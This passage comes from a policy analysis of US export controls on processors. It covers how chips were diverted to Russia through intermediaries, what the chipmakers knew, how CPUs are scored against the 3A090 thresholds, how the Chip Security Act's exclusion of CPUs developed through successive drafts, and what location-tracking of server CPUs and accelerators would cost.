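The United States also controls chips made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip that a factory in Malaysia makes with American designs or software can need the same licence for Russia as one made in Texas. BIS also warns companies about particular customers. By August 2024 it had added more than 1,000 parties with suspected links to Russia's military to the Entity List, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). BIS sends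 chipmakers private letters about other customers that may be passing goods on, and it publishes lists of red flags with the Treasury Department.

Companies do most of the checking, because there are too many sales for officials to examine. Russia's purchases of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 involved more than 800,000 transactions. A chipmaker compares its customers' names with the lists, asks who will use the product, and may audit the distributors that resell its chips. None of these checks requires a serial number, a signing key or any other feature inside the chip.

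### How much still reached Russia

Bilousova and colleagues used records of individual Russian import transactions, many of which included the producer, country of manufacture, seller, country of dispatch and Russian buyer. The table gives average monthly imports for the 45 customs codes then on the priority list, and for a wider set of 485 more detailed codes that the researchers considered critical to Russia's military industry.

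| Period | Priority goods ($ million a month) | Wider set of critical components ($ million a month) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | 1,040 | 3,210 |
| March to July 2022 | 565 | 1,690 |
| August to December 2022 | 1,040 | 2,410 |
| January to October 2023 | 932 | 2,290 |

Russia's imports of priority goods had almost halved and then recovered within a year. Bruegel's *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia* puts the 2023 total at $12.5 billion, slightly over $1 billion a month. But the goods took a different route. Companies headquartered in the countries imposing controls produced at least 43.9 percent of Russia's priority imports in January to October 2023; only 4.8 percent of the imports were shipped directly from those countries, while 86.2 percent were shipped from China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

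Intel was the largest producer, with $351 million of priority goods in those ten months, and AMD was fourth with $174 million. These totals cover more than CPUs, because Intel had bought Altera and AMD had bought Xilinx, both makers of programmable chips. Not every sale was a violation, because the controls had exemptions.

The 10 percent fall in the earlier study and the much larger fall in later ones can't be read as a trend, because they come from different data. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of Russia's priority imports fell by more than half for an extended period, and that about three-quarters of what remained came from China. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs figures, and the unofficial records became incomplete after 2023, so the institute now adds up what other countries report sending to Russia. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in the first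 edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, say that this almost certainly undercounts the trade. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures, and other countries have a reason to hide sales that might bring sanctions.

The later data suggest that Russia has had trouble replacing Western processors. Chinese suppliers took over many other categories, but in processors and controllers Hong Kong replaced the countries that had imposed controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean most of the chips are still Western designs, passing through Hong Kong. Russia may also have been using up older stock. Its monthly imports of top-tier chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million in 2021 to $63 million that December, just before the invasion.

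### Longer routes and higher prices

Bilousova and colleagues had unit counts for most chips from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, two American companies that sell only semiconductors. Average prices in Russia rose 2.6 times for Texas Instruments and 2.2 times for Analog Devices. Russia was paying more in total for Texas Instruments products but receiving fewer of them. The researchers partly attribute the increases to intermediaries, because a shipment may pass through as many as five and each keeps a margin. They also note that Russia may have switched to more advanced chips and that prices were rising worldwide.

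*Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French economics institute CEPII, reaches a different conclusion about Russian imports generally. It finds that circumvention does not explain the overall rise in import prices, and that exporters mainly raised their own margins when selling to Russia. Both accounts could be true, since a chip with an American brand may need a long route to Russia, while a Chinese seller can charge more to a buyer with few alternatives. According to Charter 97's *FT* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times article, a Bank of Finland study found that the prices of controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024.

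The highest estimates come from the KSE Institute. By 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 percent more for priority goods than China's other customers did. But Russia already paid a premium in 2021, and the top tier, which contains processors, had one of the smallest premiums. When Risinger and Hilgenstock compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with world prices, the premium was below 50 percent for most of the war, and it has apparently fallen recently. They capped the highest tenth of prices to limit the effect of errors and warn that the results depend heavily on such choices.

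A missile maker that needs one processor per missile could pay four times the usual price without adding much to the cost of the weapon. A company that wanted thousands of server CPUs for AI would find the same increase much harder to accept.

Pressure on banks seems to have worked faster than checks on goods. In December 2023 an American executive order allowed sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. A senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to Indian banks in July 2024. Russia's monthly imports from India of one tier, mostly discrete electronic components, reached $137 million in August and fell to $7 million by September. The timing is consistent with the threat of sanctions causing the drop, although Risinger and colleagues think Russia and India's efforts to balance their trade also played a part.

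### What the chipmakers knew

The Senate subcommittee examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments because their products kept appearing in Russian weapons. Its majority staff reviewed company documents and export data for a year and published their findings in September 2024. Between 2021 and 2023, the four companies' combined unit exports rose more than 550-fold to Kazakhstan, nearly 12-fold to Armenia and 2.4-fold to Turkey. These increases were visible in the companies' own sales figures. Most of the diverted chips appear to have passed through China and Hong Kong, but total exports there were far larger and fell over the same period, so the totals did not reveal the diversion.

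In early 2024, BIS gave the four companies customs data and asked them to check it against their sales records. All four found risky customers and acted on requests to stop supplying them. AMD then ran a report in its risk-analysis software and found 11 more. Investigators had been using similar data since June 2023, so the staff concluded that the companies could have found these customers earlier. At Texas Instruments, online buyers only had to tick a box to confirm that the chips were not for a military user.

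The companies also knew little about their distributors. None of the four audited every distributor's export controls each year, and Intel and Texas Instruments did no routine audits of them. In July 2023 someone sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes said to be going to Russia, along with the names of the chips. The company and its largest distributor blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor. Analog Devices showed that stricter policies were possible by setting up a team to look for suspicious resales, which blocked $66 million of sales in the company's 2023 financial year.

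In a second report that December, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the Commerce Department's enforcement "inadequate" and said the department needed more money, according to Fortune (2024).

### What recovered parts add

Trade records list the Russian importer but not the final user. Bilousova and colleagues linked at least 18 percent of Analog Devices products and 16 percent of Texas Instruments products in 2023 to buyers with established military ties. They could not say where the rest ended up. Some probably went into ordinary equipment, but since July 2022 Russian law has barred companies from refusing military contracts that the government considers necessary, so a civilian importer may also supply a weapons factory.

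Parts recovered from weapons are direct evidence of military use. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, examined 450 foreign components in August 2022 and identified 318 as American. By early 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797, of which 2,007, or 72 percent, came from American companies and only 4 percent from Chinese ones. These counts include only the parts investigators could identify, so they don't measure how many chips are in Russia's arsenal or what share of imports its military took. An old part may have reached Russia legally. But Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, told the subcommittee that a growing share of the American chips had been made after the invasion, so those chips could not have come from prewar stockpiles.

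His organisation sends a trace request to the manufacturer when it identifies a chip. AMD took three to four months to answer, but gave the manufacturing date and, where it had them, the distributor and intended user. Intel's 31 responses took one to 14 months. When asked about distributors, Intel once only referred the organisation to the list on its public website. Texas Instruments had not answered any of more than 100 requests by July 2024.

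### Whether a location check or a registry would have helped

A location check would have missed most of the recovered parts. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices made 27 percent of them, and many of these companies' chips, such as those that convert signals or manage power, have no signing key or network connection. A processor in a cruise missile also does not need to contact a landmark server. Neither Bilousova and colleagues nor the subcommittee records whether any recovered processor had ever been on a network.

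Intel and AMD processors for PCs and servers are a better fit for location checks, because many of them would eventually go online in Russia. But several countries on the diversion routes are close to Russia. Helsinki is about 300 km from St Petersburg, so a chip in Helsinki would have to answer a landmark server in the same city within about 3 milliseconds to show that it was not in St Petersburg. Many office and home connections would be too slow for that.

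A registry would have helped more, mainly by speeding up traces. An investigator with a chip's number could have looked up its first buyer instead of waiting months for the manufacturer, and tracing several recovered chips to the same distributor would have suggested a leak there. But a registry would have helped only with chips made after the controls began, and only after Russia had used them. Bilousova and colleagues also report that many recovered parts had their serial numbers erased. They recommend tamper-proof identifiers, tracking through the supply chain and a way to disable goods remotely. The permanent number inside a server CPU would still be readable after someone scraped the lid, provided the chip still worked, but most of the recovered parts probably had no such number.

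For smaller markets like Kazakhstan, the companies would have learned little from a registry that they could not already see in their sales totals. A registry would have been most useful in Hong Kong and mainland China, where diverted chips were hidden among huge legitimate sales. But it would have relied on resellers there, including those supplying Russia, to report each transfer honestly, and China had not joined the controls.

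## 2024 to 2026: CPUs cross the AI-chip threshold and are then written out of the tracking bill

The restrictions on Russia applied to processors of any speed. American rules on AI chips apply only above certain speeds, and by 2024 a few server CPUs were fast enough to be covered. Legislators then based the Chip Security Act on the same rules, so its first versions would have made companies track those CPUs too. A June 2026 version excludes CPUs by name, although its untidy wording leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion works.

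### The CPUs that crossed the line

CSET found these CPUs in 2024 while sorting more than 900 AI chip products by the licence each would need for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need an expedited licence. Under this procedure, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a company tells BIS about a planned sale and may go ahead if officials do not object. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy appeared to need a full licence.

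The Xeons matter more than the four chips with higher scores because they were ordinary commercial server processors that cloud companies were already using. For the Prodigy and the D1, CSET relied on peak speeds reported by the chips' designers. It is also doubtful that the D1 is a CPU. Each of its many cores can run its own instructions, as a CPU core can, but Tesla built the chip to train the neural networks in its driving software.

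CSET could not find the silicon area of every chip, which one of the tests requires, and it recommended that sellers get legal advice instead of relying on its list. It expected a larger share of CPUs to exceed the thresholds as chip manufacturing improved and customers asked for faster matrix arithmetic.

### How to score a CPU

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. AI chip makers usually publish the peak speed, but CPU makers rarely do. CSET therefore calculated most of its CPU scores from the design:

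TPP = cores × operations per core per cycle × clock speed in GHz × bit length ÷ 1,000

The 1,024 multiply-accumulates that AMX can do on 8-bit numbers in each clock cycle count as 2,048 operations. Suppose a processor has 64 cores and runs at 2.9 GHz when all of them are busy. These are the figures usually quoted for the Xeon Platinum 8592+, a fifth-generation model. Its score is

64 × 2,048 × 2.9 × 8 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3,041

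Because the score is weighted by bit length, a chip can't raise it just by working on shorter numbers. AMX can do half as many operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but each counts for twice as much, so the score is the same.

3A090 covers data-centre chips that meet any of three tests: a TPP of at least 4,800; a TPP of at least 2,400 with a performance density (TPP divided by silicon area in square millimetres) of at least 1.6; or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a licensing amendment to the 2026 defence bill that uses the same tests. Chips near these lower limits can use the expedited procedure, but those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, need a full licence.

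The example chip has a TPP above 2,400, so it falls under 3A090 if its silicon covers no more than about 1,900 square millimetres (3,041 ÷ 1.6). Chipmaking machines can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the chip would fall under 3A090 even if it were made of two pieces that size. But the result depends heavily on clock speed, as the table shows.

| Assumption about the 64-core chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
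|---|---|---|---|
| All cores at 2.9 GHz, AMX on | 380 | 3,041 | Covered if the silicon is no larger than about 1,900 mm² |
| All cores at the base speed of 1.9 GHz, AMX on | 249 | 1,992 | Covered only if the silicon is no larger than about 620 mm² |
| All cores at 2.9 GHz, AMX off | 48 | 380 | Not covered |

A 64-core server chip of this generation is unlikely to fit into 620 square millimetres, so an exporter who used the base speed would conclude that it needed no licence. CSET used the speed with all cores busy wherever Intel published it. BIS asks for the highest rate theoretically possible, which supports that choice, but in 2024 it had not said which clock speed to use for a CPU.

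### What CSET advised

CSET recommended neither keeping CPUs under the rule nor exempting them. An exemption would give China more chips for running finished models. It would also indirectly help Chinese companies train new models, because they could move everyday AI services onto CPUs and keep their scarce accelerators for training.

Keeping CPUs under the rule would probably only modestly limit what American companies could sell. CSET expected Intel and AMD to make versions for China with the key matrix or vector functions switched off. Intel had done something similar with its Alder Lake PC processors in 2021, disabling a vector function through microcode and later permanently in the hardware. A company running databases on a Xeon would hardly notice the loss of AMX, but a slowed-down GPU is worse at the work customers buy it for.

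The larger risk was that Chinese customers would stop trusting American suppliers. CSET thought that even a rule covering only the fastest CPUs could make these customers fear losing access to slower ones, and push them towards Chinese designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China, from all its products, not only server CPUs.

If BIS did keep CPUs under the rule, CSET wanted three changes. It asked for a standard way to calculate a CPU's speed, and for a warning sign that foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, could use to recognise a fast CPU. At the time, foundries had to investigate a design if it had both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but very few CPUs have that memory. Finally, CSET wanted BIS to check the controls on licensed designs, because a Chinese company that could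 not buy a fast CPU might still license the parts to design one. Most AI chips use an instruction set that their own designer created, but nearly all CPUs depend on technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or a RISC-V supplier.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS soon gave foundries a test that does not depend on high-bandwidth memory. Its due diligence rule of January 2025 starts from a presumption: any logic chip that a foundry makes on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a 3A090 chip for data centres. The foundry or the designer then has to show otherwise. There are three ways to do this:

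- The designer is on a BIS list of approved companies or has temporary authorisation, in which case the foundry can rely on the designer's own classification.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, which include most CPUs, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

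The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying the density of its manufacturing process by the area of the silicon. On a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion at 300 square millimetres, and many server CPUs are much larger than that. Alibaba said in 2021 that its Yitian 710 server CPU, a T-Head design, had about 60 billion transistors. A foundry that received such a design today would have to presume that it was an AI chip, whatever its matrix speed.

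Big American designers can clear their CPUs through the approved list, so the presumption falls mainly on Chinese and smaller designers. It makes sense as a check at the factory, where staff have a design file and a customer's name but may not know what the finished chip will do. But a foundry that has cleared a CPU has no duty to find out where the chip goes after the sale, which the Chip Security Act was supposed to address.

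### The bill before the exclusion

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version a week later, in response to reports of controlled AI chips reaching China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Cotton's bill applied to any chip that BIS classified under 3A090 and any computer under 4A090, without listing types of chip. It also applied to 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which BIS uses for products that belong to an older category but also meet the AI thresholds, and to any code that replaced or closely resembled these four codes. Whether the bill covered a CPU therefore depended on the CPU's speed. If CSET was right about the thirteen Xeons, the bill covered them.

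The bill would have applied to those Xeons much more broadly than the existing export rules, which require a licence only for certain destinations and buyers. Its tracking requirement covered exports to every foreign country. Intel could have sold one to a bank in Frankfurt without a licence, but it would first have had to equip the chip for location verification. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to introduce the requirement. Cotton probably did not intend to include CPUs, since the bill's supporters have insisted that they were only ever interested in GPUs for AI data centres. The bill covered CPUs because it used a category that BIS had defined mainly by performance.

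The bill also ordered a study of stronger measures, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how an illegally obtained chip functioned. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the House bill, wanted to go further. He told Reuters in early May 2025 that he was preparing legislation to make regulators write rules for tracking chips and for a form of on-chip licensing that would prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up.

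By contrast, a marked-up draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, deletes both of those subjects from the study. It also adds a statement that the bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or location hardware in the chip. Companies would have a year instead of 180 days to comply, and could prove where their chips were by other means, such as periodic audits or statements from an American company that controlled them.

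The July draft added a provision that could have helped CPU makers by letting Commerce narrow the list to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". Most buyers of a Xeon want an ordinary server, so officials could have used this power to take it off the list. But Alibaba Cloud was advertising fifth-generation Xeons as a substitute for AI chips, and Intel built AMX to make them better at AI work. Officials would have had to decide how much of this counted as marketing for AI datacenter use.

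Huizenga tried to attach the bill to that year's defence package. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), his discussion draft of 29 August, kept the same codes and the same discretion and did not mention CPUs. It was plainly unfinished, with a bracketed question from the drafters about what record the companies were supposed to maintain. The bill did not become law that year.

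### Smuggling cases and the committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government reports that the indictment of Super Micro's co-founder a week earlier had made the effort more urgent. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, says the defendants in that case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. In a separate case, which the Justice Department announced on 25 March, two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly planned to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $283,000 a chip, far more than a single GPU usually costs, so the 600 may have been servers with several GPUs each.

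The dummy servers are a reason to put a check inside the chip. An inspector who reads labels can mistake a decoy for the real machine, but a decoy could not sign a reply with the missing chip's key. The cases give less support to tracking CPUs separately, because the valuable goods were Nvidia chips and the servers around them. If a smuggler moves a complete AI server, a location check on the GPUs would also reveal that the CPUs had moved.

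Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the committee vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reports a voice vote. Both describe strong bipartisan support. The approved bill was weaker than Cotton's in one important respect, since on-site inspections were optional and only had to be "periodic", as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. An operator who knows the date can bring missing hardware back, or substitute something else, before the inspector arrives. Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as lightly researched, but the point about advance notice fits the warehouse allegations well. Commerce would choose which method applied, so it could still require surprise visits or location checks.

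### The exclusion of June 2026

Huizenga drafted another amendment, this time to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Its text, dated 28 June 2026, excludes "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", unless they are GPUs "or similar products". It also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and network switch chips whose main function is to route traffic.

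The table compares the texts.

| Text | Products it covers | Treatment of CPUs | Time allowed for the tracking requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 8 May 2025 | 3A090, 4A090, two related codes, and similar or replacement codes | Covered if fast enough | 180 days |
| House draft, 15 July 2025 | The same, but Commerce may limit the list to products marketed for AI data centres | Covered if fast enough, unless Commerce removes them | One year |
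| Draft defence amendment, 29 August 2025 | The same as in July | The same as in July | One year |
| Defence amendment, 28 June 2026 | 3A090, 4A090, further related codes, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" | Excluded by name | One year, after a report to Congress |

The exclusion therefore entered the bill between the end of August 2025 and late June 2026. Huizenga may have needed it because of a change elsewhere in the definition. The 2025 drafts let Commerce limit the rules to products marketed for *AI* data centres. In June 2026 the limit changed to cover products "designed or marketed for datacenter use", which describes every server CPU and most large network switches, so without an express exclusion it would not have protected their makers.

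Other changes made the duty more conditional. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required tracking to the maximum extent practicable. The June amendment requires tracking only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce would send to Congress within 210 days. Commerce would publish draft regulations within 270 days and final ones within a year. It could waive the requirements if tracking put too heavy a burden on American companies competing with foreign chipmakers, provided other export powers had not solved the problem.

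Because the amendment accepts audits and inventories, covering CPUs had become technically easier when they were excluded. The remaining difficulty would be the number of processors to count.

### A mismatch in the wording

The exclusion has a drafting problem. The tracking duty in Huizenga's amendment applies to a "covered integrated circuit product", which the amendment defines by the export codes. But the exclusion applies to a "covered integrated circuit", a term the amendment doesn't define or use anywhere else. On a strictly literal reading, a CPU in 3A090 is still a covered product and the exclusion has no effect.

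Commerce and the courts would probably reject that reading, because judges normally avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless and the drafters' intent is fairly clear. The problem most likely came from copying. Mast's amendment, dated a day earlier, contains the same words about CPUs, but it defines "covered integrated circuit" and applies the licence requirement to that term, so the exclusion works there. Huizenga's drafters may have copied the sentence from Mast's text, or from an earlier text that both used, without changing the term. Huizenga's text has at least one other slip, a sentence about a report on China's missile force that ends with "including" and no list.

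Servers are a harder case than loose chips. If BIS regards a particular Xeon as a 3A090 chip, a server with two of them and no GPU falls under 4A090, and Huizenga's definition covers computers under that code. His exclusion for products outside data centres expressly extends to machines that contain the chips, but his exclusion for CPUs names only the microcircuits. Someone could argue that Intel may ship the processor untracked but Dell may not ship the server untracked. Commerce could easily prevent this odd result by exempting such servers in its regulations.

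The words "or similar products" leave a little more room for argument. The bill excludes a CPU only if it is not a GPU or something similar, and the amendment does not explain how similar it would have to be. A Xeon used mainly to run databases seems to be excluded, but this is much less certain for products that put a CPU and a GPU in one package. The main definition also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", so the bill can reach chips that have none of the listed codes. A very fast CPU might fit that description, but it would still be excluded if the exclusion works as intended.

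The exclusion applies to CPUs regardless of speed, so one with a TPP of 10,000 would be as free from tracking as one with a TPP of 400. Commerce must keep revising the list of covered products, but only to limit it to data-centre products. It does not appear to have the power to add CPUs as they become faster. To track a new CPU, officials would have to treat it as similar to a GPU or ask Congress to change the law.

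The exclusion would not change the export category. A Xeon above the 3A090 thresholds would still need the expedited procedure for China under BIS's rules. A company that diverted it would still be breaking the law, but would have no duty to show where the chip was. Mast's proposal goes further in one way, because it exempts CPUs from both a new licence requirement for China and a ban on selling the fastest chips there. The exemption matters more in practice because Mast's category also includes chips that can exchange 1,400 gigabytes a second with their main memory. A server CPU with sixteen memory channels of 100 gigabytes a second each would pass that mark without a matrix engine.

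### Who wanted CPUs out

Neither amendment gives a reason for the exclusion, and its origin is unclear because the available evidence is circumstantial. Chipmakers had an obvious interest in it, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports that industry had worried about the bill's scope. The items on Huizenga's list also resemble older complaints. In 2023 a commenter told BIS that its definitions might catch routers and switches, and CSET's 2024 analysis pointed out the same problem with CPUs. The exclusion may also have come from the administration, since BIS would have to run the system.

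The best-known industry objection is about tracking in general. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the bill's mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He voted for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that customers will likewise turn to Chinese AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

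The Huawei figure is evidence that a Chinese alternative is growing, but most of that growth occurred under export controls unrelated to tracking. The satellite comparison is more useful and arguably applies better to CPUs than to GPUs. Satellite buyers could find other suppliers, and a buyer who objects to a tracked Xeon can likewise choose among many Arm-based processors, some of them Chinese. CSET's warning about Loongson and T-Head rests on the same reasoning.

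Nvidia has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. According to Eastland, it announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies on 30 November 2026, when it was under heavy pressure and three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a televised Senate hearing. The requirement suggests that Nvidia expects the software to work with cooperative customers. It doesn't show whether the software would work against smugglers, or whether Intel or AMD could do the same for CPUs that customers buy through thousands of dealers.

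### The defence bill of December 2026

Reports from November suggest, but do not confirm, that the House did not adopt Huizenga's amendment. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate version already contained the Chip Security Act and two other measures on exports to China, and that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted them in the final version. He would have had less reason to press for this if the House had passed the same provisions. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) states that the House version had nothing comparable to the Senate's proposed ban on exporting the most powerful chips. However, that ban is a separate measure, and the House could have passed the tracking bill without it.

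The two chambers then negotiated a single text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last leadership approval the negotiators needed for the three measures. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little and the package might appear within days. As of 4 December the text was not public and neither chamber had voted on it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

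According to Eastland, the tracking measure would make Commerce require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips that go abroad, a summary that also fits the earlier versions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the measures, described the aim more broadly before Huang's hearing, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Taken literally, this would include every exported CPU, but no version of the bill has been nearly that broad.

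The outcome for CPUs depends on which definition the negotiators chose. If they used Huizenga's June wording, Commerce will probably leave CPUs out, and the mismatch between the two terms will matter only if someone challenges that decision. If they kept the definition from Cotton's original bill, any CPU above the 3A090 thresholds will need a location check before export, even to an ally. Intel would then have a strong reason to ask BIS which clock speed to use.

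## 2026: How many CPUs there are and what tracking them would cost

There are too many CPUs to track them all, which is the simplest argument for leaving them out of the tracking bill. But server CPUs are a far smaller group, and published estimates for accelerators suggest that extending location checks to them would cost fairly little. Investigating false alarms would probably cost more than the checks, and lost sales could cost more than both.

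### How many chips there are

In the mid-2020s, manufacturers shipped roughly 250 million PCs and 1.2 billion smartphones a year. Market research firms compile these totals using data from manufacturers, suppliers and retailers. Their PC counts can differ by several percent, partly because they do not all include the same devices. Every PC and phone has a CPU, although a phone's CPU is one part of a chip that also handles graphics and photographs.

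Manufacturers ship perhaps 12 million to 15 million servers a year. If they ship 15 million with two CPUs each, that makes 30 million server CPUs, about 2 percent of the total for PCs, phones and servers. Counting the embedded processors in cars, routers and factory equipment would make the share even smaller.

Accelerators are harder to count because most designers do not publish how many they sell. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the numbers separately for each company. For Google's TPUs, it estimates Google's spending, mainly from press reports and the chip company Broadcom's statements about its earnings, and divides that by an average price. It estimates the price from the cost of making a chip and Broadcom's likely profit margin. If Google pays 10 percent more per chip than Epoch AI assumes, it has about 9 percent fewer chips than estimated. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies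 mainly on a figure the company disclosed, and for Huawei on analysts' estimates. Total sales had reached several million a year by 2025 and were rising quickly, so the calculations here assume 10 million a year, or one accelerator for every three server CPUs.

A rule that applied only to CPUs with matrix engines would cover fewer CPUs, but it would cover far more iPhones than server CPUs and miss many servers. Intel has put AMX in most of its Xeons since 2023, though not in the Xeon 6 models built entirely from small, power-saving cores. AMD's server CPUs had no matrix engine up to their fifth generation and did AI arithmetic on vector units. Apple has built Arm's SME into its recent phone and computer processors, and it sells more than 200 million iPhones a year. If half of new server CPUs had a matrix engine, 15 million a year would qualify, but shipment totals do not show the real share.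 A speed threshold such as TPP, or a rule limited to servers, would work better.

### The cost of setting up location checks

Estimates of the cost of tracking accelerators differ by more than a factor of ten. IAPS thought a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The system would use several dozen ordinary servers as landmarks, and IAPS expected buying and installing them to be the most expensive part. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 landmarks alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that a firmware update would add less than $1 million.

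Much of the disagreement is about how many landmarks the system needs. CSIS's figures work out to $25,000 a year per landmark. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique of the Chip Security Act, cites a range of 39 to 500 landmarks from CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, which at $25,000 each would cost $975,000 to $12.5 million a year. IAPS also assumes cheaper servers. If its budget paid for 36 landmarks over three years, each would cost less than $10,000 a year, even if none of the budget went to firmware.

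The number of landmarks depends mainly on geography, so adding CPUs to the system would not require many more. If every chip checked in once a day, ten million accelerators would generate about 116 checks a second worldwide, and adding 30 million server CPUs would raise this to about 460. With 1.5 billion PCs, phones and servers, the rate would be about 17,400 a second, or 35 for each of 500 landmarks. Each check requires the landmark to verify one signature, and an ordinary server can verify thousands a second.

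Security would add to these fixed costs. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent location by about 700 km. R Street Institute warns that attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic to knock them offline. Someone would have to guard and monitor the network no matter how many chips it served. A network that also located the servers of foreign banks and ministries would be a more attractive target.

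Each chip also has to be able to answer. Besides the secret key, IAPS lists a limited way for the rest of the chip to request signatures and a program that communicates with the landmarks. The physical hardware for communication is already on Nvidia's chips, according to AI Frontiers. R Street Institute describes three places where CSET considered putting the signing function:

- Software is the cheapest option and the least secure.
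- Hardware is the most secure, but it can't cover chips already in use.
- Firmware falls between the two, and CSET recommended it.

A CPU maker would have similar options, and changing the hardware would cost far more than updating the firmware. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU at more than $500 million and says major design changes usually take two to three years.

R Street Institute objects that a location function would open a network path into the protected part of the chip and defeat the purpose of protecting it. This seems overstated, because that part already produces signed reports for remote customers to check. The risk would come from new code that handles incoming messages. A bug in that code could be more serious in a CPU, which runs the operating system and holds data for every program on the machine.

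### Costs that grow with the number of chips

Keeping records and investigating silent chips would take up much more of the budget. The table gives a rough first-year cost under these assumptions:

- The landmark network costs $12.5 million a year, the top of CSIS's range.
- A firmware update costs $1 million for each product line. There are 10 lines of accelerators, 50 of servers, and 1,000 of PCs, phones and servers together.
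- Each chip changes hands four times, from designer to server manufacturer, distributor, reseller and final user, and each report costs 50 cents.
- One chip in 100 raises a false alarm each year, and each alarm takes two hours of staff time at $100 an hour.

| | Accelerators | Server CPUs | All PC, phone and server processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped a year | 10 million | 30 million | 1.5 billion |
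| Landmark network | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Firmware | $10 million | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Transfer reports | $20 million | $60 million | $3 billion |
| False alarms | $20 million | $60 million | $3 billion |
| Total | $62.5 million | $182.5 million | $7 billion |
| Cost per chip | $6.25 | $6.08 | $4.68 |

Tracking costs about the same per chip in all three cases, but chip prices differ widely. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Tracking would add about 0.02 percent to the price of a $30,000 AI chip, about 0.6 percent to that of a $1,000 server CPU and more than 9 percent to that of a $50 phone processor. Investigating the false alarms from all PCs, phones and servers would take 30 million hours a year, or about 15,000 full-time workers, compared with about 300 workers for server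 CPUs alone.

These totals cover one year's shipments. If server CPUs stayed in use for five years, the system would eventually have to track 150 million of them, and false alarms would cost $300 million a year instead of $60 million. But the bill covers only exports, so all three totals would be lower.

The result also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which could be well above 1 percent. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so many of the chips that go silent, like those kept offline for security, would not have been smuggled. At a rate of 10 percent, false alarms from a single year's server CPUs would cost $600 million. Waiting until chips had been silent for several months would reduce false alarms but give smugglers more time.

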